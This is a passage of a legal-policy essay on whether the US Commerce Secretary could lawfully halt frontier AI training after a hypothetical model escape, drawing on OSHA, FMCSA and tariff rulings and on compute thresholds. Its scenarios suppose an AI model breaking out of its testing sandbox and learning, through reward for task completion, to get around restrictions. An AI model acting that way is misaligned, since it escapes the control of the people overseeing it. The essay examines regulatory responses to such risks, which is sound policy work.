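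Halting A could discourage developers from reporting incidents. This may be the most serious drawback of a halt, and safety regulators in other industries worry about the same effect. A told the government about the escape and had its run stopped, while B might have had a similar escape and missed it or kept quiet about it. The FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" broadly. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm, and interprets one of them, loss of control, as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. Under that reading, A would have to report even a harmless escape.

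A reportable incident does not by itself justify a halt, since the Secretary must also find an imminent catastrophic risk. If every report led to a halt, developers would have a strong reason to define "loss of control" as narrowly as their lawyers allowed. Commerce could weaken that incentive by responding to most reports with questions or a deadline for repairs. It could also give a developer that reported promptly a narrower order than it would give one that hid the same event.

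The Secretary will also have to explain to the public why B and C are still training. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll, taken after a series of "rogue" AI incidents, in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. Stopping one company is unlikely to satisfy people that worried. Warning B and C about how A's model escaped, with A's trade secrets removed, would do more for safety than ordering them to halt without evidence. FRA did much the same after the Metro-North crash. It gave orders to one railroad and advice to the others, although the advice did not prevent the next crash.

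### Facts that would change the result

The order against A is strongest just after the escape, if the model could still get out and A wants to keep training. If A had already stopped the run and disconnected the model, the Secretary would have trouble calling the risk imminent. An order requiring Commerce's approval before A restarted would be easier to defend than a complete halt.

If B's model had escaped in the same way a month earlier and Commerce had only sent B a letter, A would probably still lose its equal-protection claim, because of the discretion the courts allow. But the Secretary would have to explain why a letter had been enough for B, and the earlier response would be evidence that the danger was not so urgent. A good answer might be that B had fixed the fault within a day, or that A's model was far better at breaking into other systems.

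The halt would be hardest to defend if an investigation traced the escape to a training method all three companies used. It would still be lawful as a first step, since only A's model was known to have escaped, but the legal case for it would weaken with time. By the first renewal, the Secretary could have had 135 days to find out whether B and C had the same problem. If Commerce had not asked them, A could fairly argue that the government was no longer dealing with the danger and was only holding back one competitor.

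## Halting every developer above a compute threshold: how it would fare in court

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce responds to the escape at Developer A by ordering everyone who is training a model with more than 10^26 operations to stop. B and C must halt too, although neither has reported an escape. A can no longer complain that its rivals were allowed to continue. But B and C can argue that Congress never authorised so broad a halt, that the government has no evidence against their models, and that the order is really a rule issued without notice and comment.

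Similar arguments have defeated two recent emergency measures that covered very large groups: a vaccination rule for big employers and restrictions on truck and bus licences for foreign drivers.

### A vaccine rule for 84 million workers

On 5 November 2021, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a standard requiring employers with at least 100 employees to adopt a COVID-19 vaccination policy. Unvaccinated workers had to wear masks and take a weekly test. The standard covered roughly 84 million people, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's report on *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*.

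OSHA used its power to issue emergency temporary standards, which take effect on publication without notice and comment. It had to show that employees faced "grave danger" from a harmful substance or agent or from a new hazard, and that the standard was necessary to protect them. Scores of states, businesses and other groups sued. One federal appeals court suspended the standard and another reinstated it, 2–1. On 13 January 2022, the Supreme Court suspended it again, 6–3, because it thought the challengers were likely to win.

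The majority read the statute as covering dangers that come with a job. Because people could catch COVID-19 anywhere, it saw the standard as a general public health measure. It accepted that OSHA could write targeted rules for jobs with special risks, but found that this standard did not distinguish occupational risk from everyday risk. The labour-law blog OnLabor (2022) noted that the agency had made some exceptions for employees at low risk of exposure at work, but these did not persuade the majority.

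The majority also held that a measure of such economic and political significance needed clear authority from Congress. OSHA had never adopted anything like it in half a century. Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed* quotes the opinion's further point that Congress had passed significant pandemic laws without enacting a similar mandate. A majority of the Senate had voted to disapprove OSHA's mandate.

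The three dissenters answered that the standard fitted the words of the statute, because the virus was a new hazard, employees were exposed to it at work, and nothing in the text excluded hazards that also exist elsewhere. On the wording, the dissent is more convincing, since fire is a workplace danger even though it is also a danger at home. The dissenters also cited OSHA's estimate that the standard would save over 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalisations in six months. The majority refused to weigh those lives against the cost to employers, saying this was a job for elected officials. An agency therefore can't rely on the size of a danger to make up for doubtful authority.

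On the same day, the Court allowed a COVID-19 vaccine mandate for health care workers (Howe, *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*). This was the rule for which the justices accepted two months of drafting. It relied on a different statute, so the comparison is imperfect, but the danger was also much more closely connected to the people the rule covered, who worked around sick patients.

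### Licences for foreign truck drivers

States issue commercial driving licences under standards set by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the trucking regulator. They can issue a "non-domiciled" licence to someone who is lawfully in the United States but whose permanent legal home is abroad. On 29 September 2025, without first taking comments, FMCSA restricted these licences to people with one of three visas, for temporary farm workers, other temporary workers and investors from treaty countries. Public Citizen, an advocacy group representing some of those challenging the restrictions, says they would take licences away from about 200,000 working drivers.

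On 13 November 2025, in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration*, two of three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the rule. They found three likely flaws. FMCSA had not consulted the states as the statute required, and although it said consultation was impracticable, the statute made no exception for that. It also lacked good cause to skip notice and comment, and it had not reasonably explained how the rule would make roads safer.

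The agency's own evidence revealed the last two flaws. FMCSA had conceded that it lacked enough evidence to show a measurable link between a driver's country of domicile and safety. It described five fatal crashes in 2025 involving drivers with these licences, out of about 2,399 fatal crashes of large trucks and buses. Those five were 0.2 percent of the crashes, though these drivers held about 5 percent of the licences. FMCSA also expected less experienced drivers to replace these drivers.

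Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson pointed out in dissent that FMCSA had described "at least" five crashes, so the real share could be higher than 0.2 percent. This is a fair criticism, but the drivers would have had to be in about 120 of the fatal crashes to match their share of licences, and the agency had not shown anything close to that.

Henderson's better argument concerned timing. FMCSA feared that advance notice would set off a rush for licences before the rule took effect. The number of licences issued had nearly doubled in the month before new training requirements began in February 2022. The majority did not discuss the rush, perhaps because it thought a rush was harmless unless the agency could show that the people getting licences were dangerous.

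FMCSA then consulted the states, considered more than 8,000 comments and published a final rule with the same three visa categories on 13 February 2026. According to *Roadblocks Ahead* (Abouhasira, 2026), the rule took effect on 16 March. The challengers again asked the D.C. Circuit for a suspension, but this time the court refused, 2–1, in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Rao. Four months later, the same two judges upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

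The restrictions were almost unchanged, but the agency no longer relied on the claim that foreign drivers crashed more often. It argued instead that a bad driving record predicts future crashes and that states have no access to foreign driving records. Katsas thought this was reasonable. He acknowledged that the rule might not draw perfect lines, but wrote that agencies have wide discretion over where to draw them.

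The rule may still fail. The D.C. Circuit was due to hear full argument on 15 September (Rose 2026, *Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court*). At the hearing, judges asked whether the safety rationale was reasonable or the department had relied too heavily on immigration status, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. The court does not appear to have decided the case by early December.

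### Whether Congress has clearly authorised a general halt

The demand for clear authority in the OSHA case comes from the major questions doctrine, under which judges will not read vague wording in a statute as giving an agency a power of great economic and political importance. Even if a halt bound only a handful of developers, they would have a good argument that the doctrine applied, because the halt could leave some of the world's most expensive computing equipment idle and delay products that many other businesses were counting on.

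Courts may not treat the government more generously in an emergency. The government argued that they should when it defended President Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts also rejected an exception to the major questions doctrine for emergency statutes, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

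Only two other justices joined that part of Roberts's opinion, so it is not binding. The other three justices in the majority relied on ordinary methods of reading a statute and saw no need for the doctrine. The three dissenters would have made an exception for foreign affairs, but all three had voted against OSHA. The government might therefore win more votes by defending an AI halt as a matter of national security than as a domestic safety measure.

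A President without a new statute might still turn to the 1977 Act. The tariff ruling would not decide that case, because a halt is not a tax and the Act expressly lets the President "prohibit" certain transactions. But the transactions must involve property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. An American company training a model in Texas on its own chips does not fit those requirements well. The government could point to foreign shareholders, but that reading would let the President shut down almost any large American company, and judges who thought OSHA had claimed too much power would be unlikely to accept it.

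Export law, which Commerce used against Anthropic in June, has a similar problem. To stop American engineers from training new models for an American company, the department would have to identify something the company was exporting.

Congress can avoid most of this by stating the power plainly. A standby statute could let the Secretary suspend, by a single order, all training above a stated number of operations. Including limits would help, because they suggest that Congress thought about the power and meant to grant it. Roberts contrasted the 1977 Act with tariff statutes in which Congress capped the rates, set time limits such as 150 days, and required investigations first.

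The FRONTIER Act would not be enough to support an industry-wide halt. If the Secretary used the Act's power over individual developers to order one, B and C could win on the ordinary meaning of the text, without relying on the major questions doctrine.

### What 10^26 operations measures

Engineers commonly estimate C, the total number of operations in training a language model, with the formula C ≈ 6ND. N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

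The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For models that use only some of their parameters for any given token, N includes only the active ones.

Take a model with 10^12 active parameters and 1.5×10^13 tokens of training text:

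C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.5×10^13 = 9×10^25

If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer that trains a model with 9×10^25 is 10 percent below it. The developer then trains the model further, for example on mathematics and coding problems, using another 2×10^25 operations. This brings the total to 1.1×10^26, 10 percent above the threshold. A halt covers this developer only if the further training counts towards the total.

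Commerce would have to settle that in the text of its rule. Otherwise it could lose in court, as FMCSA did on 13 November 2026. The agency wanted to withhold more than $73 million in highway money from New York because the state had issued commercial licences that lasted longer than the holders' immigration documents. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the state because the regulations then in force did not contain the requirement FMCSA was enforcing (Rahman, 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*). If a halt order referred only to "training" and Commerce later decided to include practice problems, a developer at 1.1×10^26 could make the same argument.

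Developers could also plan around the threshold. A developer could train a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.6×10^13 tokens and finish at 9.6×10^25 operations. That model would probably be about as capable and as dangerous as one trained slightly past the threshold. The formula is also only approximate. It leaves out some of the arithmetic that a model performs on long texts, so Commerce would need the developer's own computing records when a model is close to the threshold.

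The threshold also creates a timing problem. A developer with 50,000 chips, each averaging 4×10^14 operations a second, would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations. If a halt applied only to runs already past the threshold, a developer that had just started a run could keep training for almost two months after the Secretary declared an emergency. The order would have to cover runs that developers plan to take past 10^26, and the Secretary would have to find out what each developer was planning.

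### Whether the threshold tracks the danger

Few models are known to have crossed 10^26. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report comparing frontier AI laws up to June 2026, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May, Epoch tracked three models above the threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26.

The real number is almost certainly higher now, because developers have released stronger models since May and outsiders can estimate a model's training compute only if they know enough about it. None of the three models is Anthropic's, although its Mythos model had alarmed the White House in April with its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. Either Anthropic trained Mythos with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would make the threshold a poor guide to danger, or Epoch could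 not tell whether it had used more. Either way, Commerce could not safely use a public list to decide whom to halt.

The three listed models would help developers in court. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, and neither is known to have caused a catastrophe. A developer would cite the models, as the drivers' lawyers cited the crash figures, to show that the class the government chose has a good record. Commerce could fairly reply that three models are too few to reveal the risk of a rare disaster, and that older models are weak evidence about newer ones. That reply would explain why the record doesn't show safety, but the Secretary would still need evidence of danger.

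The best evidence for a compute threshold would be a comparison of models above and below it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Suppose its tests showed that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations could break out of a standard test environment and no model trained with less than 5×10^25 could. A judge would probably accept a threshold between those two numbers, even if nobody could say exactly where the danger began. But if two models above the threshold failed to escape and one below it succeeded, B and C could argue that the Secretary should have based the halt on test results rather than compute.

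Commerce might try FMCSA's second approach and argue that nobody can yet verify whether models of this size are safe. That is a reasonable basis for an ordinary rule, such as one requiring tests before release, but a much weaker one for an emergency halt, because a lack of information does not show an imminent hazard.

Compute is more useful for deciding which developers the government should watch. Training runs of this size are expensive and hard to hide, and developers can measure them before anyone knows what the model can do. The oil-train order of 2014 used a rough quantity to decide which railroads had to send information to the states. The government could likewise require a developer that passes 10^26 to report the run, let federal testers examine the model and keep detailed logs. If the threshold were somewhat too low, some developers would have to do unnecessary paperwork.

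Even for such duties, lawmakers disagree about how firmly to rely on a compute threshold. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties at 10^25, but the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model. California's legislature considered a similar provision for SB 53, its 2025 law, but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them. Governor Newsom had argued for flexibility when he vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the largest ones.

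CSIS also raises the opposite possibility, that models around 10^26 might run for months without serious incidents while the frontier moves on to 10^27. A statute that fixed the number permanently would cover many harmless models. But if Commerce can change the number easily, it can also choose one that catches or spares a particular company. If the Secretary set the threshold at 1.05×10^26 a week after the escape, and C's run was at 1.04×10^26, A and B would reasonably suspect that the Secretary chose that number to spare C. The 10^26 figure is less open to this suspicion because the Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order, long before anyone knew which companies would be training in 2026.

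### Choosing by company instead

Some laws add a revenue test to the compute threshold. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers above 10^26 operations that also had at least $500 million in annual revenue, and CSIS reports that New York's final law and a Massachusetts bill use the same test. A Michigan bill would use spending instead of operations, covering a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on computing for all its models in the past 12 months.

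A compute threshold for a single training run would miss the earlier work behind a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on the final training of its R1 model, but the experiments and earlier models behind it seem to have cost much more. The Michigan approach could count that work because it is based on a year's spending.

A company-based test suits continuing duties, such as publishing safety plans and protecting whistleblowers, because a large company can afford them and keeps building models. It works badly as the trigger for a halt, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. The OSHA standard had a similar flaw, since an employer's size is a poor measure of how likely its workers are to catch a virus from one another.

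### Writing the rule before the emergency

FMCSA's two attempts suggest that Commerce could defend the same threshold much more easily if it adopted the threshold after notice and comment. An emergency halt for every developer above 10^26 would look like a rule, so Commerce would need good cause to skip notice and comment unless the standby statute provided its own procedure.

Good cause would be easiest to show in the first days after A's escape, if the evidence suggested that other models could escape in the same way. Commerce could also argue that developers with advance notice would rush to finish their runs or copy the models to another country. FMCSA had evidence of an earlier rush and still lost, so Commerce would have to show both that developers were likely to speed up and that finishing the runs would be dangerous.

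Commerce could more safely propose a standby rule before any emergency. The rule would set out how to count operations, which developers a general halt would cover, what evidence the Secretary would need and how a company could get out of the halt. Developers could then object to a bad definition before it was used. In an emergency, the Secretary would decide only whether the conditions for a halt existed. A court would probably give the threshold the same latitude Katsas gave the visa categories and concentrate on the evidence of danger.

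If Congress also required the Secretary to consult other departments or the states, and made no exception for emergencies, a court could suspend the halt solely because the Secretary had not consulted them. The drafters could avoid this by requiring consultation before the order "where practicable", and otherwise within a few days after it.

The Secretary would also have to take seriously the losses a halt would cause people who relied on the old rules. The court noticed that FMCSA called the drivers' costs minimal, although it had elsewhere described the licence as "a high-value economic credential". In its final rule, the agency admitted that the drivers had something to lose and explained why safety outweighed it. A developer will have signed long contracts for chips, electricity and data centres, so Commerce should estimate how much a halt would lose developers on those contracts and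 explain why a shorter or narrower halt would not be enough.

A broad order also carries the risk that a court will suspend it for everyone. FMCSA asked the D.C. Circuit to limit any suspension, but the judges suspended the entire rule 45 days after the agency had issued it. One successful challenger could similarly free every AI developer from a halt, including one whose model was dangerous. If the Secretary had issued separate orders to A, B and C, the order against A could survive even if the others failed. The Secretary could get some of the same protection by issuing both a general halt and an individual order against A based on A's logs.

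### Halting everyone who uses a dangerous method

Suppose investigators trace the escape to a training method. A gave its model long computing tasks and rewarded it only for finishing them, and the model learned to get around any restriction that kept it from finishing. B and C use the same method, but a fourth developer, D, does not. The Secretary could order every developer to stop using this method, whatever the size of its training runs.

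This would be a shared-feature order, like the grounding of one aircraft type, and it would use a much better feature than the amount of compute. It would bind B and C, because they do the thing that made A's model dangerous, but not D. The majority in the OSHA case said the agency could regulate special risks in particular workplaces, and this order follows the same principle. Congress would still have to authorise orders covering more than one developer.

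The Secretary would first have to show that the method caused the escape. A's logs could show what the model did, but perhaps not why. Federal testers could train several small models with the method and several without it, then compare how often each group tried to get around restrictions. If only the first group did, the case against the method would be fairly strong. B's and C's logs could strengthen it if they recorded similar attempts that nobody had noticed. Without such tests, one escape by one model would more easily justify questioning B and C than ordering a halt.

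Results from small models may not hold for large ones, because a method that is harmless in a small model could be dangerous in one capable enough to escape. The order could then cover the method only above a minimum amount of compute. It would rely less on that threshold than a general halt would, because the Secretary would already have evidence of what makes the models dangerous.

Defining the method is hard because training methods have no part numbers like those FRA used to ban certain tank cars. If the order described A's method in detail, B could change one detail and continue. If it covered any training that rewards a model for completing tasks, it might stop nearly the whole industry, including D. The Secretary could instead describe the harmful feature, such as rewarding a model for finishing a task without checking whether it broke a restriction. Developers would need a quick way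 to ask whether a particular run was covered.

The government also may not know which developers use the method, because they keep such details secret. The statute could let the Secretary require every developer above a reporting threshold to answer a short questionnaire within two days, with penalties for false answers. The 10^26 line would be a good threshold for this purpose, because it would be used to identify whom to question, and the answers would determine who had to stop.

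Such an order could also be less disruptive than a complete halt. Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model, so B might be able to go back to a copy saved before it began using the method and continue from there, losing only some weeks of work. A complete halt might still be necessary if investigators could not determine when the dangerous behaviour began.

If nobody can identify the cause, this option isn't available. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it at least had evidence from two similar crashes of one design. After a single escape with no known cause, the Secretary would have little evidence that other developers' models shared the fault, and an order against A alone would be much easier to defend.

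### Equal treatment and the developers with no known fault

A general halt has an important advantage over an order against A alone. No covered developer can use A's halt to finish first, so each has less reason to rush its own safety work. A also falls less far behind its competitors by reporting the escape. But a developer that reports an incident would still stop its own run along with everyone else's, which may deter some from reporting.

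During a halt, developers just below the threshold could keep working and catch up, while halted developers could still run smaller experiments to improve their methods. Companies in other countries would continue unless their own governments acted. A short halt might therefore change which developers lead more than it slowed development. An agreement with other governments would help much more than a lower threshold at home.

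Using a halt to end the race also raises a legal difficulty. Under a statute based on imminent hazards, the Secretary must identify a danger that the halted work presents. Competition may well make everyone careless, but that is a problem across the industry over years. If Congress wanted the Secretary to act on it, Congress should say so in the statute. Otherwise B and C could argue, as the employers did against OSHA, that the agency was using its power over one kind of danger against a broader one.

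A halt would mostly burden developers that had done nothing wrong. If B has better security than A, keeps its models off the internet and has tested them for this behaviour, stopping B prevents little harm. Customers also could not turn to another developer for the next model.

Releasing developers individually would reduce this burden. A pipeline operator can ask for release from a general order when the hazard no longer exists on its own lines, and a halted developer should have the same right. Under an order against a training method, B could seek release by showing that it had never used the method or had gone back to an earlier copy of its model. Under a halt based only on compute, B's only obvious way out would be to show that it was below the threshold, which has nothing to do with whether its model is safe.

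A general halt therefore needs safety conditions for release. B might have to show that the model could not reach the internet, that federal testers had tried and failed to make it escape, and that staff could stop the run within minutes. These tests would not prove the model harmless in every situation, but since the Secretary would have no specific evidence against B, it would be reasonable to release B once it had dealt with the kind of failure that prompted the order.

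FMCSA's final rule made no exception even for some people plainly outside the agency's main concern, such as immigrants who had come to the United States as children and probably had no foreign driving record to check. Katsas accepted this, partly because state licensing clerks kept misreading the immigration codes that would have identified these immigrants. Commerce could not make that argument about a handful of developers, because its specialists could examine each application for an exception separately. The 14 days that the FRONTIER Act allows for deciding whether to lift an individual order would be a sensible deadline for these decisions too.
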